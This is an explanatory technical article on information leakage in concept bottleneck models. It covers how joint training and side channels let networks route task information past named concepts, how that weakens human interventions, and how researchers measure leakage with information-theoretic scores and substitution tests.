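# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models and adversarial training against it

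## Concept bottlenecks and the control they promise

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of properties people can name, then computes its answer from those predictions. An ordinary image classifier identifies a bird from the pixels of a photograph through layers of unlabelled numbers. A concept bottleneck model has one layer whose units stand for attributes such as black wings or a hooked beak, and it must predict the species from that layer. A person can read the layer to see which attributes the model predicted, and can change a value to see how the answer changes.

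Researchers built early versions of concept bottleneck models for recognising faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method resizes one layer of almost any network to have one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pushes each unit to match its concept.

One of their two test cases was CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species. They used 112 yes-or-no attributes as concepts. A property with several possible values takes up several units, so wing colour, in an example from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), becomes "has wing colour red", "has wing colour brown" and so on. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half the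 crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged. All photographs of a species therefore share one list of attributes, which is enough to identify the species.

### Two parts and two losses

The concept encoder g maps the photograph x to predicted concept values ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those values to a predicted species ŷ = f(ĉ). For the birds, f was a single linear layer, so the score for "crow" is a weighted sum of the attribute values.

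Each training photograph comes with its true attributes c and its true species y, so there are two errors to reduce. The concept loss L_c measures how far the predicted attributes are from the true ones, and the task loss L_y does the same for the species. A designer who wants to train both parts together minimises

L_y + λ L_c

where λ is a number chosen in advance. A large λ makes accurate attributes the priority. As λ goes to zero the model turns back into an ordinary classifier, with a layer of 112 units that mean nothing in particular.

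Training both parts on this sum is joint training, and there are two alternatives. In independent training the encoder learns attributes from photographs, while the label predictor learns species from the *true* attributes; the two meet only at test time. In sequential training the encoder also learns first, on L_c alone, but the label predictor then learns from the encoder's predictions, mistakes included. Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network on the birds:

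| Training | What the label predictor learns from | Species error | Average attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True attributes | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Predicted attributes, encoder fixed | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | Predicted attributes, encoder still learning | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | No attributes | 17.5% | 9.3% (read out afterwards) |

Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy because the encoder can adjust its concept values to suit the species task, but this also encourages the encoder to leak information through those values.

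A second choice is what the encoder passes to the label predictor. If the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.9, a model with soft concepts passes on the 0.9, while a model with hard concepts can pass on only 0 or 1. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gets a prediction from a hard model by sampling many lists of zeros and ones, in which "black wings" is 1 nine times out of ten, and averaging the label predictor's outputs. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded score from which the probability is computed. The joint bird model in the table passed on logits, and a version of it that passed on probabilities had a species error of 22.4%.

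### Interventions and steering

In an intervention, a person sets a concept value at test time and the model recomputes its output. A birdwatcher who cannot name the species may still see that the wings are red, and can correct an encoder that predicted black. Koh and colleagues simulated this by looking up the true attributes. They treated wing colour as one question, so a single answer set all the wing-colour units. A model that runs on logits has no natural value for "true" or "false", so they set the unit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "true" and the 5th for "false".

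Species accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes, made in random order. Improvement took fewer corrections in the other test case, in which knee x-rays were graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

The same mechanism gives explanations of the form "had the model not detected a narrow joint space, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". These explanations describe the model's behavior, but they don't establish that the concept causes the disease, because an intervention changes only what the label predictor receives.

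Interventions do not always help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ as low as 0.01, putting in the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate. The independently trained model, whose label predictor had learned from true concepts, gained the most from a full set of corrections. Koh and colleagues concluded that good task accuracy and good concept accuracy do not guarantee that a model responds properly to correction, and most of the later argument about leakage starts from this finding.

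In a language model, the same operation can control what the model writes. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer near the output of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. For a set of news articles, the concepts were world, sport, business and technology. To steer the model towards sport, they set the sport unit to 100 and the other three to 0, then had it generate 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with no prompt. A separate classifier judged whether the text was about sport. The steerability score is the share of texts judged to match the target concept. They also built a chatbot with four such units, two that detect whether a user's request is benign or harmful and two that steer the reply towards a benign or toxic answer.

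Steering differs from correcting a bird classifier because the user is giving an instruction rather than restoring a true value. A setting of 100 may also lie far outside the values the unit produced in training.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 33,000 concepts with Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. Each concept has its own learned direction in the model's internal state, and the scores for the next token are an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. To amplify a concept, they add its direction to the internal state at every layer from a chosen depth onward. They scale this addition separately for each concept so that the largest possible effect on any token is the same for every concept. To suppress a concept, they subtract its direction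 and also lower the scores of the tokens that the direction makes more likely. The model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### When the concepts are not enough

All of this assumes that the named concepts determine the answer. The cleaned bird attributes do so by construction, but most real concept sets do not, a problem called concept incompleteness. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts read off a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on the rest of the body, which the biopsy concepts do not describe. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that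 incompleteness is normal, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

Hard concepts can greatly reduce accuracy when the model has few concepts to work with. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) cut the number of bird attributes from 112 to 22. The accuracy of a model with hard concepts fell from 69.6% to 47.9%, while that of a black-box network fell from 68.6% to 64.8%. When they cut the concepts for a dataset of 50 kinds of animal from 85 to 9, the hard model's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 68.2% and the black box's hardly changed.

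The usual remedy is a side channel, a group of units beside the concept layer that have no assigned meaning and also feed the output:

y = f(c, z)

Here c stands for the concept values and z for the side channel, which is also called a residual, a bypass or an unsupervised layer. The network computes z from the same input as c, and z can hold any information that reduces the task loss. Marcou and colleagues' model, which has 20 side-channel units and a training term that rewards correct answers after intervention, reached 68.2% on the birds with 22 attributes and 91.8% on the animals with 9 concepts.

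Designers have added these units for different reasons. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits Sawada and Nakamura with the idea that a concept layer leaks because it is too small to carry everything the network needs to pass on, so adding unsupervised units should reduce the leakage. In text generation, a side channel is almost unavoidable, because knowing that an article is about sport does little to help predict whether its next word is "the" or "scored". Sun and colleagues added an unsupervised layer because no list of concepts covers everything needed to write sentences.

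A side channel puts this control at risk, however. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a direct path from input to output prevents clean intervention on a single concept, because that path may also carry information about the concept. Marcou and colleagues tested a deliberately oversized side channel of 500 units on the reduced bird set, without the special training term. Correcting more and more attributes, such as wing colour, left the species accuracy almost unchanged.

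### Measuring information

Arguments about what a concept value or a side channel contains use three quantities from information theory, and the example of a coin can explain all three.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

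Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A) is the entropy of A and H(A | B) is the average entropy of A that remains once B is known. If a friend reports the result of a fair coin flip but gets it wrong one time in ten, the report reduces uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A report that is always right would carry 1 bit, and a random one would carry none.

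Cross-entropy scores a forecaster by the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a fair coin, a forecaster who always gives heads 50% scores 1 bit, which is the coin's own entropy, and one who always gives heads 90% scores 1.74 bits. No forecaster can average below the entropy. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers, and it also provides a way to estimate the other two quantities. The true entropy of a bird's species given its photograph can't be computed, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier and uses its cross-entropy as the estimate, which is too high if the classifier is weak.

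A concept set is complete when I(y; x | c) = 0, meaning that the photograph adds no information about the species once you know the attributes. Havasi and colleagues measure this with a completeness score, I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), which runs from 0 to 1. For example, suppose there are four equally common species, two with black wings and two with red, and the photographs are clear enough to tell all four apart. Identifying the species takes 2 bits of information and wing colour supplies 1 of them, so a model whose only concept is wing colour has a score of one half.

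### Two routes for leakage

That missing bit can reach the output through the concept values or through a side channel. If the encoder gives "black wings" a value of 0.93 for one black-winged species and 0.97 for the other, the label predictor can use the difference to tell them apart, even though the unit is supposed to report only wing colour. This is leakage inside the concept values. A side channel may properly carry the missing bit, but it may also carry wing colour. That information then bypasses the concept unit, so correcting the unit doesn't remove it. Rounding concept values to 0 or 1 removes most of the leakage inside them but doesn't affect leakage through the side channel.

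Researchers have responded to leakage in three ways. Some prevent it by design, for instance with hard concepts or separate training. Others train a classifier, the adversary, to predict the concepts from the side channel while training the network to make that classifier fail. This is sometimes done through gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the network. Koh and colleagues suggested an adversarial loss in 2020, and Sun and colleagues built one into their language model. Espinosa Zarlenga takes the third position, that some leakage is necessary when the concepts are incomplete, and harmless as long as the model stays accurate and interventions still work. The three camps disagree about whether an adversary erases concept information or only makes the network encode it in a form that adversary cannot detect, whether removing leakage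 makes a model easier to steer, and whether adversarial training ever stabilizes.

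## Why networks send task information past the concepts

Joint training minimises L_y + λ L_c, where L_y is the task loss and L_c is the concept loss. The task loss falls whenever useful information about the answer reaches the label predictor through any unit. The concept loss penalises small differences between concept values only slightly and doesn't apply to the side channel at all. If the named concepts don't fully determine the answer, a network can therefore lower its total loss by encoding the remaining information in those small differences or in the side channel.

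### Small differences in a concept value

This example again has four equally common species, two of which have black wings. Black wings are the named concept, C. The two species in each pair differ by a striped tail, U, which nobody annotated. The model has one concept unit and no side channel.

| Species | Black wings (C) | Striped tail (U) | Value without leakage | Value with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
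| 1 | yes | yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | no | no | 0 | 0.05 |

If any value above 0.5 counts as "yes", both encoders have a concept accuracy of 100%. But the value without leakage carries only 1 of the 2 bits that identify the species, while the value with leakage carries both, since every species has its own number. The extra bit is task leakage, because the predicted concept contains more information about the label than the true concept does.

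Encoding the extra bit raises the concept loss, a cross-entropy measured here in nats. The leaking encoder assigns the truth a probability of 0.95 half the time and 0.85 the other half, so its average concept loss is 0.107 nats, compared with zero for perfect certainty. Without leakage, the label predictor can do no better than assign equal probability to two species, which gives a task loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. With leakage, the task loss can fall to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss when 0.107 λ is less than 0.693, or when λ is below about 6.5. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model used a λ of 0.01, but its concept loss covers 112 attributes, so the two values of λ are not directly comparable.

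At a higher λ, the encoder can still leak task information by using smaller differences between concept values. If it uses 0.999 and 0.99 instead of 0.95 and 0.85 (and 0.01 and 0.001 at the other end), leaking adds 0.0055 nats to the concept loss and still lowers the total loss up to a λ of about 125. Values closer to 0 or 1 add even less, so no λ rules out leakage in principle. In practice, leakage is limited because the label predictor needs very large weights to distinguish 0.999 from 0.99, and any noise in the encoder will blur the difference.

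A model that passes on logits avoids that limit. As logits, 0.95 and 0.85 become 2.9 and 1.7, while 0.999 and 0.99 become 6.9 and 4.6. The second pair adds less to the concept loss, and its values are now also easier to tell apart. This fits the results of Parisini and colleagues, who trained models at low, intermediate and high λ. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a higher level for logits than for probabilities. Beyond a λ of about 10, models often learned the task badly or leaked more again.

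Leakage also adds less to the concept loss when photographs are unclear. If half the wing is hidden and the best available prediction for "black wings" is 0.9, an encoder that outputs 0.95 or 0.85 instead, depending on the tail, adds only 0.016 nats to its concept loss. The task loss falls by the same amount as before, so leaking now lowers the total loss for λ up to about 44.

The leakage causes errors when someone intervenes. A birdwatcher looks at a bird of species 2, confirms the black wings and sets the unit to 1. The label predictor has learned that the highest values mean species 1, so it now misclassifies a bird it had classified correctly. If the birdwatcher does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though every value they entered was true. Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with a λ of 0.01 may have had a milder form of the same problem, since its grades became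 slightly less accurate when they put in the true concepts.

### Joint training in practice

In 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found strong signs of this in the knee x-rays, reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained joint models, with λ = 1, whose concept layer held only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with an oracle, a label predictor given the true value of that concept. If the layer were a real bottleneck, the model could do little better than the oracle. The oracle's typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept, while the joint models' was 0.44 to 0.50. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single unit was carrying most of the information about the grade that the network could extract from the x-ray.

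Margeloiu and colleagues argued that separate training removes the incentive to encode task information, since an encoder trained only on L_c gets no signal about the grade. Their sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the oracle, but the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09 of a grade. They counted this as similar performance, though in hindsight it looks like a small amount of leakage.

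Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, studied what happens when a concept is missing. In their toy task, the answer is the majority value of three independent yes-or-no concepts. Two of the concepts settle the answer in the half of cases where they agree, and the rest must be guessed, so accuracy from two concepts alone can't exceed 75%. A joint model with units for only two of the concepts scored over 90% when λ was 0.1 or less. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), although the concepts are unrelated in the data.

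They then added a third unit with no assigned meaning, hoping it would encode the missing vote, but it didn't do so consistently across runs. The two named units still predicted the missing vote with an AUC of nearly 0.7, and the third unit sometimes carried information about the named concepts. This is evidence against the idea that adding spare units is enough to remove leakage from the concept layer.

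An informal experiment on the bird photographs suggests that separately trained networks can encode the extra information in similar ways. It used the noisy original attribute labels, on which joint models reached about 70% species accuracy and sequential models about 40%, so leakage probably contributed a lot to the joint models' accuracy. When the label predictor of one joint model received the concept values from another, it could use most of the extra information. Both models had started from the same kind of pre-trained image network. Models trained from scratch did not share an encoding in this way, and large differences in λ weakened the effect, so the shared encoding seems to come largely from features learned in pre-training.

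In the same experiment, a sequential model's label predictor did better on concept values from joint encoders than on those it had trained with. An encoder can apparently pass on much of the extra information just by changing when it marks a concept as present, even if the label predictor was not trained with that encoder. Freezing the label predictor may therefore not be enough to block leakage.

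### Leakage without an incentive

In these joint models, the task loss reaches the encoder. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage also occurs in sequential training, where it does not. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and their true labels revealed nothing about the task. Without leakage, the model with soft concepts should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

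A soft value for the concept "four" can leak task information because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and images of different digits lie at different distances. The values of the "four" unit correlated with position along the main direction of variation among the images (−0.72), and position along that direction alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

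Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) illustrated this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* with four clouds of points on a plane, at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clouds. The task label alternates from one cloud to the next, so the concept does not help predict it. An encoder that learns only the concept gives higher values to higher points, so its outputs form four levels in the same pattern as the four species in the table. A label predictor that looked up the nearest training examples reached 85.6% accuracy with the soft values and 49.5% with values rounded to 0 or 1. On a version of the digit task with threes and fours removed, the accuracies were 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with rounded ones.

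Concept annotation can add to the problem. Because all photographs of a bird species share one list of attributes, an encoder can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heat maps of the pixels influencing the "wing pattern" units covered the whole bird in both joint and independent models. They warned that heat-map methods may be a poor tool for this question.

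More concepts let more of the image through, even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and defined each "concept" as lying on one side of a plane. They then predicted odd or even from these concepts, on images of 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard values | Accuracy, soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
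| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that predicts directly from the pixels scores 99%. The accuracy achieved with hard values is not leakage in the strict sense, because the true concept values contain that information. But it shows that a model can predict well from concepts unrelated to its task.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state this as a proposition for a newer kind of concept model that needs no annotation. These models use CLIP, a network that maps images and phrases to vectors in one shared space. The value of a concept such as "pointed ears" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector. If image vectors have d dimensions and a linear rule can separate the classes, then on the order of d random concept vectors are enough, with high probability, to keep the classes separable.

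Let C be the matrix whose rows are d concept vectors, so that a d-dimensional image vector z produces the concept values s = Cz. Random vectors are almost always linearly independent, so C has an inverse and z = C⁻¹s. The concept layer therefore only changes the coordinates, and any linear rule W on the image vector can be rewritten as a rule on the concept values, since Wz = (WC⁻¹)s.

Easy tasks need far fewer than d concepts. CLIP's vectors here had d = 512 dimensions, but 64 random phrases from a dictionary were enough for about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object. A linear classifier on the full vectors got 94.6%. With 60 concepts, phrases that a language model wrote for the task got 90.9% and random ones got 89.2%. The choice of phrases mattered more for the 200 bird species, where 400 relevant concepts got 65.1% and 400 random ones got 52.2%.

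Wang and Paschke respond by arranging the classes in a tree, which first separates animals from vehicles, and giving each branching point its own small set of concepts. Random concepts must then separate the classes at every branching point, so a tree with m branching points needs about m times as many random concepts. On CIFAR-10 with 60 concepts, the tree scored 76.5% with random phrases and 91.6% with relevant ones. The tree also keeps vehicle concepts out of decisions about animals, whereas a flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to identify a cat.

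### Copies in the side channel

A side channel makes leakage easier, because the concept loss doesn't apply to it. CIFAR-100, for example, has 100 classes in 20 groups of five. If the group is the named concept, knowing it leaves five candidate classes, so the side channel only needs to add 2.3 bits. The full identity of the class takes 6.6 bits, and ordinary training does nothing to stop the side channel from carrying all 6.6. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) used this dataset in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* and warned that the label predictor may then take the group from the side channel instead of the concept units.

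Some overlap between the side channel and the concepts is hard to avoid, even when the side channel carries only properties outside the named concepts, because properties of real objects are correlated. Marcou and colleagues give the example of a bird's breast colour and the colour of its underparts. If only breast colour is a named concept and the side channel carries the colour of the underparts, it also provides a good guess at breast colour.

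Copies of a concept in the side channel weaken an intervention on the concept unit because they take some of its weight in the label predictor. Suppose the predictor is linear, nine side-channel units each copy a concept on the same scale as the concept unit, and the score for some species should rise by W when the concept is present. Any ten weights that add up to W will do this. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squares, gives every unit W/10. Training tends towards this even split because weights on identical inputs receive identical gradients, so they stay equal if they start at zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, also evens them out.

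When a user changes the concept from 1 to 0, the nine copies still hold 1, so the score falls by only a tenth of W. The model's accuracy would not have revealed this beforehand. With k copies at s times the scale of the concept unit, the concept's share of W is 1/(1 + ks²), so a single copy at three times the scale has the same effect.

Wider side channels have room for more copies. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that widening the side channel may improve performance but makes the concepts less important. In that paper's model, an intervention leaves the side channel at its predicted value. The arithmetic also fits Marcou and colleagues' result with 500 side-channel units, where correcting the attributes hardly changed species accuracy.

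Sun and colleagues saw the same danger in language models, where the final layer may rely so heavily on the unsupervised units that the concept units become irrelevant to the next token. Their training loss could make this worse because it penalises large weights to the vocabulary from the concept units but not from the unsupervised units. In the ten-unit example, penalising only the concept unit's weight would push it to zero, and the prediction would depend entirely on the copies.

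Networks can use a side channel even when they don't need it. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, tested this on a task where the model adds two handwritten digits and the concepts fully determine the sum. They replaced the side channel's values with values that did not depend on the image. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their answers, including models whose label predictors were powerful enough to compute the sum from the concepts alone.

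In another test, a linear label predictor judged whether a celebrity in a photograph looked young. Many of its largest weights were on side-channel units. Debot and Marra trained another version with a penalty for relying on the side channel, and its large weights were on named concepts such as grey hair instead. Accuracy was 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it, so most of the reliance on the side channel was unnecessary, at least for this task.

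### Label predictors that are too weak

Repeating concept information can sometimes help a network solve its task. Suppose the correct label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear label predictor computes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. It needs w₁ + b and w₂ + b to be positive, and b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be negative. No weights can meet these conditions, because both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would have to be both positive and negative.

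A side channel lets a linear label predictor compute the exclusive or of two concepts, which it can't do from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra point out that one extra unit can encode "the first concept without the second", another can encode the reverse, and the linear layer only has to add them. This side channel contains only concept information, but removing it would ruin the model's predictions. On the digit-addition task, their models with linear label predictors were either very accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

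A model without a side channel can put the same combinations into its concept values. Parisini and colleagues changed the tasks in three synthetic datasets so that the answer was no longer a linear function of the concepts, but kept a linear label predictor. Even with the true concepts, this predictor could reach only 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy. The full models leaked more than models trained on the original, linear tasks in 7 of 9 comparisons, and a high λ was generally not enough to offset the increase. Designers often choose a linear label predictor because people can read its weights, but those weights are less informative if the concept values already contain part of the computation.

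Missing concepts had a more consistent effect. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Missing concepts are hard to distinguish from a weak label predictor, because both reduce label accuracy when the predictor is given the true concepts. A designer can tell which is responsible by training increasingly flexible label predictors on the true concepts. If a more flexible one closes the accuracy gap, the original was too weak. If none does, the concepts are incomplete, and a model that beats all of these predictors must be getting information from somewhere other than the true concept values.

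## How leakage is measured

Comparing a model with flexible label predictors trained on the true concepts can show that the model leaks, but not how much or through which units. To find that out, some researchers estimate the information in the concept values. Others replace part of the label predictor's input and check how the predictions change.

### Information in a single concept value

Parisini and colleagues score task leakage by comparing how much the predicted concept Ĉ and the true concept C each reveal about the label Y:

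task leakage = max(0, [I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by the label's entropy puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the four-species bird example, the true wing colour supplies 1 of the label's 2 bits. The leaking encoder, with values such as 0.95 and 0.85, supplies both, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Values of 0.999, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.001 would also score 0.5, because mutual information depends on whether the values differ, not on how far apart they are.

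Since the score is a difference, errors by the encoder can cancel out leakage. Suppose the "black wings" unit ignores the wings and reports the striped tail instead. The tail supplies 1 bit about the species, exactly as much as wing colour does, so the score is 0 even though everything in the unit is leaked. The chain rule for mutual information explains this:

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

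I(Y; Ĉ | C) is the label information that the unit adds to the true concept, and I(Y; C | Ĉ) is the label information in the true concept that the encoder did not pass on. Both are 1 bit in this case. A designer therefore needs to check concept accuracy as well as the score, and for this unit the accuracy would be only 50%.

Inter-concept leakage compares pairs of concepts. Suppose wing colour and tail pattern are both named concepts. They are independent across the four species, so I(C₁; C₂) = 0. A wing unit with a different value for each species fully determines the tail pattern, so I(Ĉ₁; C₂) is 1 bit, all of it leakage. Parisini and colleagues use a slightly different quantity, the amount by which the information shared by the two predicted concepts, I(Ĉ₁; Ĉ₂), exceeds I(C₁; C₂). This quantity also counts anything else the two units share. If both move towards 0.5 on blurred photographs,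 the score rises even though neither unit contains the other's concept.

Comparing a predicted concept with its own true value would always give a score of zero. I(Ĉ₁; C₁) cannot exceed I(C₁; C₁), because I(C₁; C₁) is the concept's entire entropy and no prediction can reveal more than that.

Working with one unit or one pair at a time also misses information spread across units. Suppose small differences in the wing unit show whether the bird faces left, and small differences in a beak unit show whether "faces left" and "has a striped tail" have the same answer. Together, the two units reveal exactly whether the tail is striped. But if half the birds of every species face left, neither unit alone reveals anything about the tail, and the small differences in one unit are independent of those in the other.

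Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, because concept values are continuous and their distribution is unknown. Parisini and colleagues estimate them using nearest neighbours. For each photograph, an estimator of this kind finds the distance to, say, the third-nearest concept value from the same species, then counts the photographs of any species within that distance. A low count means the value identifies the species well.

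The estimates are noisy when there are few examples per class, and CUB has only about 59 photographs per species. The leakage score subtracts one noisy estimate from another. Setting negative values to zero biases the score upward. If a concept doesn't leak and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.02, the average score will be about 0.008. Parisini and colleagues still found their scores less noisy than earlier ones, and the scores correlated with how models responded to interventions.

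### Information beyond all the true concepts

Makonnen and colleagues measure the added information directly, for all concepts together:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

One measure of leakage compares two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The estimated leakage is the drop in cross-entropy from the first to the second. For the four species, the cross-entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit when the wing unit encodes only the tail. When two units encode the tail only jointly, this measure detects the information that the pairwise scores miss.

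A weak classifier overestimates entropy, so the leakage estimate is too high if the first classifier is weak and too low if the second is. The estimate can even be negative, which true mutual information cannot be, as in some of Makonnen and colleagues' smallest experiments. They reduce the error with temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by a constant so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

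They validated the measure on synthetic data with controlled leakage. Some features of each example determined its true concepts, others entered the concept values purely as leakage, and the label depended on both. Reducing the leakage lowered the estimates in nearly all settings, but how steadily the estimates fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. It is therefore reasonable to use the measure to compare similar models with the same classifier, without putting much weight on the exact number of bits.

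### Irrelevant concepts and shuffled labels

Information in a concept value has no effect on the answer if the label predictor ignores it. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025), in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore score the decision itself. Their measure, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, quantifies how much a decision relies on irrelevant concepts, as when the model mentioned earlier used "side doors" to identify a cat. They found that models can match the best accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively.

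The failure in the four-species example is different. Black wings are relevant to the species there, and the problem is the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. A designer who checks only whether the right concepts contribute could miss this problem.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tests for leakage by giving each training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and retraining the model. The shuffled labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with one another but contain no information about the image or its class. A model that really predicts through its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

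| Model | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 1.0% |
| Park's model (hard concepts, with correlations between them) | 1.0% |
| Stochastic model (concept logits follow a joint Gaussian) | 5.0% |
| Label-free model (continuous values fitted to CLIP similarities) | 65.3% |

The label-free model was about as accurate as with the real labels. This is less surprising given Wang and Paschke's result on random concepts, since the 892 shuffled concepts are in effect arbitrary measurements of the image.

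Shuffling shows how much a design can leak when its concepts are useless. Leakage improves accuracy less when the concepts are informative, so a model trained on them may leak less. The test also doesn't suit models with a side channel, because that channel can keep accuracy high without the concepts.

### A low score with a complete bypass

All the information scores above are computed from the concept values, so they can give a clean result for a model that doesn't use its concept values at all.

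*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic benchmark with images of two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines the type from body parts such as the head, the antennae and the feet, which may be flat or pointy. Because the researchers generate every robot, they can choose which concepts to name and which to leave out. In one version, the concepts are those an annotator would list after seeing a limited sample, which included only six of the ten foot types. The other four foot types appear on 40% of the test robots, and no concept describes them.

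Skirzyński and colleagues trained four kinds of model on this version and computed Parisini and colleagues' two scores, using one training run for each:

| Model | What determines the label before any intervention | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | One value per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A learned vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
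| Probabilistic model | A random vector per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based model | The image | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

On these numbers, the energy-based model leaks about one-thirtieth as much task information as the standard one. It learns a score, called an energy, for how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and picks the combination with the lowest energy. But until someone intervenes, it predicts the label directly from the image. Its concept values contain almost no leaked information because the label doesn't depend on them. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms in its loss, so that it learned no concepts, its accuracy rose by about 8 points.

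A low task-leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model computes its output from the concept values alone, which a model with a side channel never does.

Measuring information can also mislead in the other direction, by finding information that the label predictor hardly uses. Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes on the concept embedding model's vectors to tell pointy feet from flat ones. On robots with new foot types, a probe trained on other such robots was over 99% accurate, while a probe trained on familiar types was 30% to 90% accurate, depending on the run. The vectors encoded foot shape, but neither the probes trained on familiar types nor the model's own label predictor could reliably decode it for new types. In one run, pointy feet changed the label predictor's score for "Glorp" by 8.4 on familiar types but by only 0.1 on new ones.

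### Three substitution tests

To find out what a label predictor uses, a researcher can replace its concept values or its side channel and recompute the prediction. The right outcome depends on whether the named concepts are complete:

| Replacement | Complete concepts | Incomplete concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts of the same input | Accuracy rises to the level the true concepts allow | Accuracy rises or holds, and the remaining errors come from missing or misread unnamed properties |
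| Concepts of another input | The prediction becomes the other input's label | The prediction fits the other input's named properties and the original's unnamed ones |
| Side channel of another input | The prediction stays the same | The prediction changes only to labels that fit the original concepts |

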